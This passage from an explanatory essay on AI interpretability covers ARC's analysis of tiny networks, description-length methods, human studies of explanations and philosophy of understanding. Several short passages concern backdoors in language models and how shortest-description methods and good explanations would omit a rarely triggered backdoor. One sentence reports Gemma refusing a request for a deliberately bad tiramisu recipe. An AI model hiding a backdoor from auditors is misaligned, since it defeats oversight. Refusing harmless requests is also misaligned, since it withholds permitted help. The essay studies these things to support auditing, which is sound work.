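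Someone who had no explanation of the two-number network and expected it to guess at random would register about 1 bit of surprise for each correct answer, or about 1,000 bits after 1,000 correct answers. With a good explanation, the total is small and doesn't grow with the number of correct answers.

The smallest network that ARC walks through has two hidden neurons, reads two numbers and has 10 parameters. It makes about one mistake in 13,000. Because it uses only multiplication, addition and ReLU, the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and within each wedge the difference between the network's two scores has the simple form *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the inputs. The explanation rests on three sets of checks:

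- The signs of the 10 weights, and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size, must come out right. This is 14 yes-or-no checks, or 14 bits.
- In four of the wedges, the correct one of *a*₀ and *a*₁ must be larger, which adds 4 bits.
- In the other two wedges, *a*₀ and *a*₁ must be equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, which adds 11 bits for each wedge, or 22 in all.

The total is 40 bits. These facts also imply an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or roughly 1 in 13,000. This matches the measured rate, so almost no surprise remains.

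ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total is at most the number of bits of optimisation used to choose it. Training that finds a network as good as the best of 2⁴⁰ random ones has done 40 bits of optimisation. ARC thinks 40 is plausible here, because training probably had to make the two coefficients nearly equal in those two wedges. But ARC didn't measure this number, so even for a ten-parameter network, the claim of full understanding rests partly on judgement.

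The explanation passes a practical test, because someone who knows it can write a better network by hand. ARC's handmade version uses only the weights +1 and −1 and never makes a mistake. If the list is 3 and then 1, its hidden neurons go from (3, 0) to (0, 2), and the final scores are −2 and 2. The second position has the higher score, so the network correctly picks it as the location of the second-largest number. If the list is 1 and then 3, the neurons go from (1, 0) to (2, 0), the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

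### Why checking every case stops working

A person can check six wedges in an afternoon, but the number of wedges can grow exponentially with depth. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and each combination of these states can have its own formula. The 10-parameter network applies ReLU four times, twice for each of its two inputs, so there are at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A network with 16 hidden neurons and ten inputs applies ReLU 160 times, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸, though many may be impossible.

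An explanation that needed even one check per combination would also fail, because its surprise could far exceed the number of bits in the weights. A network with 432 parameters, stored at 32 bits each, takes up only 13,824 bits. If a million combinations occurred, checking them at 1 bit each would take a million bits, over 70 times as many as copying out the network.

The 32-parameter network is already deep enough that ARC looked for shortcuts. It has approximate symmetries, so one check can cover several cases. ARC used these symmetries to estimate the network's accuracy about as efficiently as by running it on random inputs. ARC says it more or less understands the network, though it is less certain about this one than about the others.

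| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Length of list | Accuracy | Handmade version | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | Not understood |

In the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function and found simple formulas for five of the 16. One approximately tracks the largest number before the latest one, or zero if none of those is positive. Another tracks how much the latest number raised that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with the largest so far, in two cases leaving out one earlier number.

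It helps with this task to find the maximum of the list with each number left out in turn. For the list 2, 7, 5, these maximums are 7, 5 and 7. The maximum falls only when the largest number is left out, and it falls to the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten such maximums and is right 99 per cent of the time.

But the handmade network has 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has 16. ARC couldn't match most of those 16 to anything in its design. The other 11 neurons mostly have many strong connections, and the five formulas are approximations whose errors ARC didn't account for. The handmade network shows one way to do the task well, but it doesn't explain why the trained network gets 95.3 per cent right or which lists it gets wrong.

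### Whether anyone has met ARC's challenge

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights, with no more error than random sampling gives for the same amount of computation. This is one case of the matching sampling principle from section 3. A program that just printed "95.3 per cent" would be right by luck, so ARC suggests testing the method on many copies of the network with noise added to their weights.

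Sampling is hard to beat here because running the network once takes only about 2,900 multiplications. With 29 million multiplications, someone could run it on 10,000 random lists and typically estimate its true accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A deduction has to come as close using the same number of multiplications.

Readers who tried the challenge in the comments made some progress. One explained about 99 per cent of the variance in four of the neurons with a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. They called this far from complete by ARC's standards because they had only partly worked out how the weights produce the pattern. Another found that, after a large number arrives, the set of active neurons follows a fairly stable sequence, so several steps can be combined into one linear calculation. Asked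 to use this to estimate the network's accuracy, they said they were getting close, and later posted code but were not sure it followed the brief.

Neither claimed to have met the challenge, which still seems to be open. The abstract of Hilton's 31 August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026), describes matching sampling as a practical intermediate target that "can be surprisingly difficult to achieve".

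ARC expects that a successful approach would mostly automatically combine features like these with case-by-case checks that exploit symmetries. A person might not be able to read the resulting explanation, even for a network whose weights fit on one page. ARC says its approach is perhaps not "interpretability".

### Looking for the shortest description

Researchers can analyse small networks by hand, but for large ones they need an automatic way to choose between explanations. Several methods do this by searching for the shortest explanation.

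Ayonrinde, Sharkey and a colleague proposed in 2024 that researchers should score sparse autoencoders by description length. Suppose one person wants to send a list of activations to another who already has the dictionary. The message has to give the position of each active entry and its strength, plus whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct:

message length ≈ *k*(log₂ *n* + *s*) + error

where *n* is the number of entries in the dictionary, *k* is how many are active, and *s* is the number of bits for each strength. The dictionary has a length too, but one copy serves for every message.

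This score gives a reason to stop splitting features. Expanding the dictionary from 1 million entries to 34 million adds about 5 bits to the position of each active feature. If 300 features are active, the message gets about 1,500 bits longer, so the larger dictionary is worth using only if it saves more than that through smaller errors or fewer active features. The score also rules out giving every activation its own entry, because the dictionary would be as long as the data it is meant to summarise.

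A short message about activations still says nothing about how the network gets from one layer to the next. Parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Sharkey and others have worked on since 2025, tries to shorten the description of the weights instead. It writes them as a sum of components:

*W* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₘ

The components must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. Researchers test the last condition by removing the supposedly unneeded components, wholly or in part, and checking whether the output stays the same.

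Splitting a layer into simple components can reduce how much someone must read to understand how it handles one input, even if the complete account gets longer. The simplest kind of component multiplies one list of numbers by another. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each of these components takes 2,000 numbers to write down, compared with a million for the whole layer. If the layer splits into 5,000 components, the full list has 10 million numbers, ten times as many as the layer itself. But if an input needs only 20 of the components, a person studying that input has to read only 40,000 numbers.

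Splitting a network's weights into components could help with the problem in Bushnaq's elephant example (section 7), since the components are pieces of the computation and don't depend on a dictionary chosen beforehand. However, the first demonstrations used small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. Checking whether a decomposition is right is much harder when nobody knows the mechanisms.

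A third approach is to change the network so that it has a shorter description. Gao's team at OpenAI, whose circuits section 2 described, trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one in 1,000 is nonzero. For each of a set of simple programming tasks, the team then removed every part of the network that the task didn't need. One task is to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In what remained for this task, one early neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the type recorded by the second.

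On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. But a sparse network takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary one of similar ability. At that rate, a sparse equivalent of a model that cost $100 million to train would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. The team also had difficulty keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. It has early results on linking sparse networks to existing ordinary ones, which matters more for frontier models because nobody is likely to replace them at that price.

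The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is considering another kind of compression for its estimators. An explanation would describe a structured random process that could plausibly have produced the network's weights, and the estimator would treat everything else about the weights as random. ARC's estimators already work on some networks with purely random weights, so this would in effect make a trained network a case they can handle. ARC doesn't think the idea works quite as stated.

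### What compresses and what doesn't

All these methods face the same limit, because only regularities can be compressed. An equation can replace a table of pendulum positions, as in section 2, but a directory of a million random seven-digit phone numbers takes about 23 million bits however cleverly someone encodes it. Most possible strings of data are like the directory. There are far fewer short descriptions than longer strings, so fewer than one in 1,000 strings of any given length can be shortened by more than ten bits.

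Many things a language model learns combine a rule with exceptions. English verbs usually form the past tense by adding "-ed", but "go" and a couple of hundred others don't. The shortest accurate description is the rule plus a list of exceptions, because a reader who gets only the rule will expect the model to write "goed".

Sophistication, a notion the Alignment Research Center hopes to build on, measures only the length of the rule in a description and ignores the bits needed to pick out one particular case that fits the rule. A random string has almost no sophistication, because "it's random" is all there is to understand about it. Likewise, memorizing a million phone numbers would add a great deal to a model's description length but almost nothing to its sophistication.

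A short rule may also take far too long to use. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. A short training program specifies its weights, as with the Go network in section 6, but computing them means repeating the training. ARC suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

A network trained on modular addition can move from memorising answers to using a rule. Nanda and colleagues found that the general algorithm formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised sums, and that training then removed the memorised parts. Barez and colleagues describe an explanation in which weight decay, a penalty on large weights, leads the circuit for the rule to eventually replace the circuit for memorising because it is more efficient. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which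 a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too few examples.

The number of examples matters because a rule takes a fixed amount of storage, while memorising takes more with every answer. As a rough analogy, if the rule for addition took 10,000 bits to store, memorising would take less storage for fewer than about 1,500 sums, because each answer between 0 and 112 takes about 6.8 bits. A frontier model may therefore have memorised some things that follow a simple rule, because it rarely saw them in training.

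*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* discusses a transformer that Stephen Casper trained on labels that followed a secret rule. He challenged others to recover the rule. The solvers worked out how the network assigned its labels, but argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from the network because it had never really learned the rule. Casper marked the challenge "solved" with an asterisk.

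Some irregularities in a network are not stored facts. Batson (2026), in *Interpretability*, compares trained networks to living things, which have robust structures but also quirks that reflect the world they evolved in and accidents of their evolution. The 432-parameter network has no facts to store, since its task can be stated in one sentence and its test inputs are random numbers. What remains unexplained in it must therefore be mostly the untidy way it carries out that task. The same could be true of many parts of a frontier model.

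In *Explaining computational phenomena*, Christiano (2026) formalizes his first bet from section 3, that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The contest on random networks mentioned in section 3, which is separate from the AlgZoo challenge, has produced a small test of this bet. According to jamesrahenry, a participant, two teams independently found that multiplying one standard estimate by about 0.992 makes it three times better on the contest's measure, but nobody can derive that number. Christiano would presumably expect someone to explain it eventually.

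Choosing the shortest description also tends to leave out rare exceptions. Suppose describing a backdoor takes 1,000 bits, and omitting it adds 20 bits of error each time its trigger phrase appears. Including the backdoor shortens the total only if the phrase appears more than 50 times. If the phrase appears once in a billion tokens, that takes over 50 billion tokens. On any smaller sample, a method that correctly finds the shortest description will leave the backdoor out.

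### From hundreds of parameters to a trillion

A model with a trillion parameters is about 2.3 billion times as large as the network that ARC can't explain. ARC argues that because language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, fully understanding a language model would practically require understanding the AlgZoo networks first.

That argument is strong as a test of methods, but a large model may do the same task differently. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how the language model Llama-3.1-8B handles sums that wrap around, such as finding the month five months after October. The small networks do this in one step. Llama first adds the numbers in the ordinary way, 10 + 5 = 15, and then converts 15 to the third month, March. Like the small networks, it uses waves for the addition. It uses the same mechanism for days and hours.

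The researchers isolated just 28 neurons involved in the addition, which is an encouragingly small number for a model of Llama's size. They didn't analyse how Llama converts the sum, 15, to March, so the explanation in a real language model is incomplete even for a task that researchers have studied in small networks for years.

Larger networks could be easier to explain in some ways. The 432-parameter network has fewer hidden neurons than ARC's handmade version, so each neuron may have to do several jobs. A larger network might keep those jobs separate, as Gao's sparse networks do. For networks with random weights, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their estimates is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* is the width and *K* is the highest order of cumulant they track. If they are right, widening such a network without adding layers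 would make it more predictable. Nobody has shown that this is true of trained networks.

Modular addition is also an unusually favourable task. Every number plays the same role, so one formula covers all 12,769 sums. Few of the tasks people give a language model have such symmetry. Researchers could check their explanations of the network by running it on every possible input, but they still argued for years about which algorithm it used. Nobody can run a frontier model on every input, so a mistaken explanation of one could be much harder to notice.

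## What people can take in, and whether they can learn a model's own concepts

Researchers have tested how well people use explanations of different sizes, and one study tested whether people can learn concepts that only a machine had. The explanations in these experiments were tiny compared with any account of a frontier model, so the results show what makes an explanation harder to use, but not the limits of what people can understand.

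### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked people to recommend food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. The explanation was a list of rules, such as that an alien that was calm, or that was grumpy on a rainy day, might want dairy or vegetables. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact would change the answer.

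The researchers recruited 900 people online but analysed only the 367 who passed a set of practice questions. For these participants, each extra line in the explanation added about one second to the time they took to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added about six seconds. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both settings, but the effect of extra lines was significant in only one.

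None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they had told participants to put accuracy first, so harder explanations mostly slowed people down. In an earlier version of the work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), accuracy fell slightly as explanations got longer.

New concepts may have slowed participants down more than extra lines did because participants could skip lines that didn't apply but needed every new concept to reach the answer. That is encouraging for anyone using a complete account as a reference work, since its length would matter less than the number of concepts needed for each question. But that number could be large. If all of the nearly 300 features active on a typical token at one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet were new to the reader, and each took six seconds, following that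 token through that layer would take nearly half an hour. Lage and colleagues never tested more than five new concepts at once, and the time per concept might well rise with larger numbers.

People took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a change would alter the answer than to make a simple prediction, and they made more mistakes. Auditors often need to ask such questions, for example whether a model would still behave well if it thought nobody was watching.

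### When more detail makes people worse

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model was a formula that multiplied facts about an apartment by fixed amounts and added up the results. One version used only the floor area and the number of bathrooms, and another used eight facts. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The two versions gave the same predictions for almost all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

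In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. A rough calculation from the published test statistics puts their advantage at about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. People who saw the eight-fact formula were the worst, by about 0.6 standard deviations, and did worse even than people who saw no formula. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, but it appeared again when they repeated the experiment with lower prices.

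Seeing the formula also made people less likely to correct the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't, by about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. The exception was the experiment where people made their own estimate before seeing the model. In the last experiment, warning people that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd number of bathrooms.

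The researchers, however, had used the same formula to design this test. They could see that the formula overvalued extra bathrooms, so they knew which apartments it would get wrong. Seeing the formula helped them find a weakness, although it hindered people who were just working through a series of estimates. An auditor of a frontier model would be more like the researchers, but would have far more than eight numbers to examine.

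Other experiments suggest that the effect of an explanation's size depends on the task. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features in an explanation affected people's ability to tell which model was more accurate. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written and visual explanations of an AI system's advice on medical cases. Participants took 36.0 seconds per case with no explanation and 43.1 seconds with both kinds together. They spent no more time on cases with incorrect explanations than on cases with correct ones, so they don't seem to have examined the incorrect ones more closely.

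*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) warns that a more complex explanation may help an algorithm that has enough data but make people do worse. This is a problem for the suggestion in section 5 that language models could stand in for people in early tests of explanations, because a language model might pass a test with an explanation that no person could use.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

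The participants in these experiments had minutes to use an explanation, whereas experts spend years learning the concepts of their field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that most of a model's concepts are not truly alien to people, but if some were, even years of study wouldn't help. Chess is a good place to look for alien concepts, because programs have long played it better than people.

Although AlphaZero taught itself chess, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

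They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so for each position the researchers could compare the continuation it preferred with others it had judged worse. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that separated the two:

*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every step *t*

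Here *z*⁺(*t*) is the list of activations after *t* moves of the preferred continuation, and *z*⁻(*t*) is the list at the same point in a worse one. A direction that meets this condition represents something more strongly present in AlphaZero's preferred moves. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something and favoured directions with few nonzero entries.

This gave them many candidates, some of which represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Two filters removed most of them.

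The researchers first filtered the candidate concepts for teachability. For each one, they collected example positions and looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of them. They trained this "student" on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students learned a concept much faster from its examples than from random positions.

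The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from games between strong human players, and extracted a set of basic patterns from each group of activations. They then calculated

novelty = error using patterns from human games − error using patterns from AlphaZero's games

where the error measures how badly a combination of patterns reproduces the concept. A concept passed if this number was positive however many patterns they used.

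The first filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, so fewer than 2 per cent passed both. The novelty score is only indirect evidence that people lack a concept, because players might know an idea that rarely comes up in their games.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same study, names the four grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without a name or description for any concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

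| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but this seems too small, since gains and losses this spread out can't give a standard error much below 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that.

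### What the grandmasters may have learned

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to attack a knight, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn left Black's king more exposed. In one continuation, this let White give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still come out ahead. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called its bishop move clever. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of the four new ones afterwards.

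The researchers found this concept hard to put into words. They describe it roughly as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's, but warn that this may not capture its full depth. The grandmaster may therefore have learned to use a concept that neither they nor the researchers could define.

Some concepts didn't transfer to the grandmasters. In the preprint, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about gaining space at the cost of material, but rejected its move in a later puzzle based on the same concept because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult or require more examples to learn. Grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, so their scores may understate what they had learned.

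The scores could also overstate how much the grandmasters learned, because the examples may have just encouraged them to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues consider this possible but think it is less likely with top players, who routinely look for unusual ideas. The test of the AI students included a comparison with random positions that could separate this effect from learning the concepts, but the test of the grandmasters didn't. The researchers rightly call the study a proof of concept, since it had four players and about 50 puzzles at each stage.

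The result is still good evidence that people can learn at least some new concepts from a machine. It is much weaker evidence of how many they can learn, because the teachability filter was meant to remove the concepts that couldn't be taught. It is unclear how many of the rejected candidates were unteachable. Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6 per cent to the rule for choosing a student, which may have removed many concepts because earlier versions of AlphaZero already knew them. Either way, the success rate of eight in 13 applies only to the concepts that survived the filter. The filter also tested whether a concept could be taught to another version of AlphaZero, which may have little to do with whether a person could learn it.

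### From a few concepts to millions

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts. Someone who learned ten new concepts every day for 40 years would learn about 146,000, or just over 1 per cent of the 12 million live features that Templeton and colleagues found at one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. That might be enough if nearly all the other features were already familiar, like the one for San Francisco. But nobody knows what share of a frontier model's features is unfamiliar to people, and each person might be able to learn only the ones close to their own expertise. Schut and colleagues chose world-class players because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn AlphaZero's concepts.

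Learning concepts one at a time also doesn't teach people how they combine. Schut and colleagues looked for a single concept behind each plan, but acknowledge that a plan may involve several. A player who had learned two concepts separately might still be unable to predict what AlphaZero would do when those concepts suggested different moves. A language model has hundreds of features active at once, and predicting their combined effect could be harder than learning any one of them.

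### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for concepts that models have and people lack. These words would make discussion more efficient, as "fork" and "pin" do for chess players, who would otherwise have to describe each pattern from scratch. A new word would also remind researchers that a model's concept may differ from the human one it resembles. If they instead called a neuron that responds to positive reviews a "sentiment neuron", they might assume that the model's concept of sentiment is the same as theirs.

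To teach a model a new word, they add one entry to its vocabulary and adjust only the list of numbers that represents that word. The training data consists of prompts *x* that contain the word, each with a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected one *y*⁻. Training finds the list of numbers *e* that minimises the average loss:

min over *e* of E[*L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻)]

The loss *L* is low when the model favours the preferred response. All other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

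Hewitt and colleagues tested three new words on Gemma, Google's language model. One replaced "ensure" in requests for a response of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met these limits when the request used "ensure", but often did when it used the new word. Another was used to request variety. Without it, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when guessing a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a randomly chosen answer, compared with 69 per cent for ten random guesses. With the new word, Gemma's guesses were much more varied.

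Only the third word conveyed a concept from the model to people. It stood for whatever Gemma itself rated as a good response. Gemma gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 to responses to requests for "extremely" good answers in this sense, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused, and refusals were often the responses it rated lowest. This gives some idea of Gemma's standards, but the researchers didn't test whether people could learn the word well enough to predict Gemma's ratings.

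A word also makes a concept quicker to mention, but not necessarily easier to learn. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and say a useful word should stand for something just beyond what people already understand. Naming a concept may even slow people down at first. In the experiment with the aliens, people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when Lage and colleagues wrote a new concept out in full each time than when they defined it once and then used its name. But those names appeared only a few times, and a word presumably becomes more useful as people reuse it.

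Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for concepts instead of exhaustively mapping a model's features and circuits. They argue that such a map wouldn't scale to large models, and that biologists who mapped every connection in a worm's nervous system still didn't meaningfully understand the worm. They also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models surpass people at more tasks. New words could help people talk about the concepts they choose to study, but a vocabulary small enough to learn would leave most of a model's features unnamed.

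A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), taught models several new words at once and asked them to explain the words in ordinary English. One model described a word it had learned from incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such a description, the researchers put it into a prompt and measured whether the model's behaviour changed as it should.

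Some descriptions passed this test even though they would mislead a person. The researchers found words they call "machine-only synonyms", which people see as unrelated but which affect the model in similar ways. Someone who took one as an explanation would learn the wrong concept, and only testing that person's own predictions would reveal the mistake.

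## What philosophers of science count as understanding

Testing for a machine-only synonym by asking people to predict what a model will do assumes that someone who predicts well has understood something. Most philosophers of science would accept that, but they disagree about what else understanding requires. Whether someone counts as understanding an account of a model can therefore depend on which philosopher's theory is applied.

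Suppose a machine has written a correct account of a language model with a billion parts. Each entry describes when one part is active and how it affects the others. When the model refuses to translate a harmless recipe, a program searches the account and finds that 40,000 parts contributed. Do people now understand why the model refused?

### An account that people can work with

The philosopher Henk de Regt would ask whether anyone can use the account. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) restates the criterion from his 2017 book. Scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is consistent, and rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to a group of scientists if it has qualities that help them use it. They need these qualities because applying a theory takes skill.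 In each case, they have to decide what to approximate and what to ignore.

De Regt also proposes a test, by which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, anyone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder. Kostić and Khalifa extend the test to models and other representations in neuroscience, which has many models but few general theories. Their version suits an account of a network better than De Regt's does.

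To pass de Regt's test in the recipe case, someone would have to see from the account, before running anything, that replacing "carving knife" with "spoon" would make a refusal less likely. Nobody could see that in a list of 40,000 entries. But de Regt offers the test as a sufficient condition for intelligibility, not a necessary one, so an account that fails it may still be intelligible. *Technological Understanding* (2025) cites the philosopher Mieke Boon, who prefers a broader standard, the ability to use a theory in reasoning to solve relevant problems. A specialist with a good search tool and a week to work might meet Boon's standard for this one refusal.

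What counts as intelligible also depends on people's skills, and de Regt and Dieks (2005) argued in *A contextual approach to scientific understanding* that it can change over time. Specialists who had worked with mechanistic accounts of AI models for years might recognise consequences that a beginner would miss, as experienced chess players do.

Astrophysicists understand some processes even though nobody could follow every step. De Regt and colleagues describe a simulation of a massive black hole tearing a star apart. Telescopes had detected visible and ultraviolet light from such events, but nobody was sure where it came from. In the simulation, a bubble of gas formed around the star, and its surface was at the right temperature to emit that light. Astrophysicists can explain the light by describing the bubble, without following the vast number of calculations in the simulation. People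 could understand the refusal in the same way if the 40,000 contributions formed a comparable structure.

In his review of de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khalifa objects, among other things, that a just-so story could be consistent, fit the evidence and be easy to use. This matters for interpretability because a simple story about a few features is easy to use whether or not it is true.

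### Knowing more of the explanation

Khalifa's own theory, in his 2017 book *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, is that understanding comes in degrees. People better understand why something happened when they grasp more of its correct explanations and how these fit together, or when their grasp comes closer to scientific knowledge. Such knowledge requires them to consider plausible rival explanations and compare them using good evidence, so that they could not easily have ended up with a false belief.

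On this theory, a person who learns 1,000 of the 40,000 contributions understands the refusal better than one who learns ten, other things being equal, and learning the last one makes no special difference. Someone who accepts the entries because a machine wrote them also understands less than someone who has disabled some of the parts, watched what happened, and ruled out the rival explanation that the model misread the language of the recipe.

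An account gives nobody any understanding if nobody has read it. In *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, Lawler makes a similar point against de Regt, whose criterion seems to require only that an explanation exist. She argues that someone also has to take a stance towards it.

Khalifa and de Regt would probably disagree about how much someone understands if they had memorised all 40,000 entries and had excellent evidence for them, but couldn't foresee the effect of changing a word. De Regt and Dieks think understanding also requires the ability to use knowledge, which someone can lack even when they have the knowledge. Khalifa doubts that understanding requires any special ability beyond those involved in scientific knowledge of explanations, so he could credit this person with a good deal of understanding. Being unable to foresee such effects would be a serious problem for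 a safety auditor.

### What a good explanation leaves out

Michael Strevens would object to the list itself. In *Depth* (2008), he turns a full causal story into an explanation by removing details, or making them vaguer, for as long as what remains still guarantees the event. This leaves only the details that made a difference. If a brick breaks a window, for example, its exact weight can become "heavy enough", and its colour can be left out.

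Suppose the model refuses whenever the contributions add up to more than 10, and each of the 40,000 parts contributes 0.0003, for a total of 12. Removing any one part would leave 11.9997, so no single part makes a difference to whether the model refuses. Even removing any 6,000 would leave 10.2. A good explanation in Strevens's sense would therefore drop the list of parts and state that enough of them were active.

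How much a short explanation helps depends on what the parts have in common. If they all respond to weapons, the explanation is that the model treated the recipe's knives as weapons, which a person can grasp at once. If they have nothing in common, the reader learns little from the explanation.

For Strevens, then, an explanation draws on only part of the complete account. How much it includes depends on the question, because explaining why the model refused at all takes less detail than explaining why the probability of a refusal was 93.2 per cent. This is awkward for auditors, because a part that detects the trigger for a backdoor makes no difference to the output on an ordinary prompt, so a good explanation of that output omits it.

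Catherine Elgin goes further in *True Enough* (2017). She argues that statements everyone knows to be false can be part of our understanding. The ideal gas law assumes molecules that take up no space and don't attract each other. No real gas has such molecules, but the law still helps people understand real gases because the difference hardly matters at ordinary temperatures and pressures. Strevens also allows such idealisations, but he thinks they work by signalling that something, here the size of the molecules, makes no difference. Elgin doesn't think a useful falsehood has to stand for a truth in this way.

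On her view, a slightly false summary could give people more understanding than the correct billion-part account. The label "detects weapons" is strictly false if the parts it describes also respond weakly to kitchen tools, but it might still predict most of what they do. In the recipe case, however, that weak response caused the refusal, so the label leaves out the cause. The gas law also fails in some conditions, such as when a gas is about to condense, but physicists know roughly when to expect that. Nobody has comparable knowledge of when the labels on a network's parts fail.

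### A chip and two brains

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested what researchers can learn from a complete description. They studied the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors that was used in early home computers and games consoles. Their simulation of the chip let them read the state of every transistor at every moment. They treated three video games as the chip's behaviours and analysed it with standard methods from neuroscience.

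In one experiment they removed transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, from starting. Each transistor does something very simple, such as helping to add two binary digits, and has no special connection with any game, but a neuroscientist might have concluded from this result that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. The other methods also found patterns, but Jonas and Kording concluded that these did not reveal how the chip processes information. An engineer explains the chip as transistors that form logic gates, which form adders and registers, which carry out a program's instructions. The data recorded the behaviour of all these structures, but the researchers didn't identify them in their analysis.

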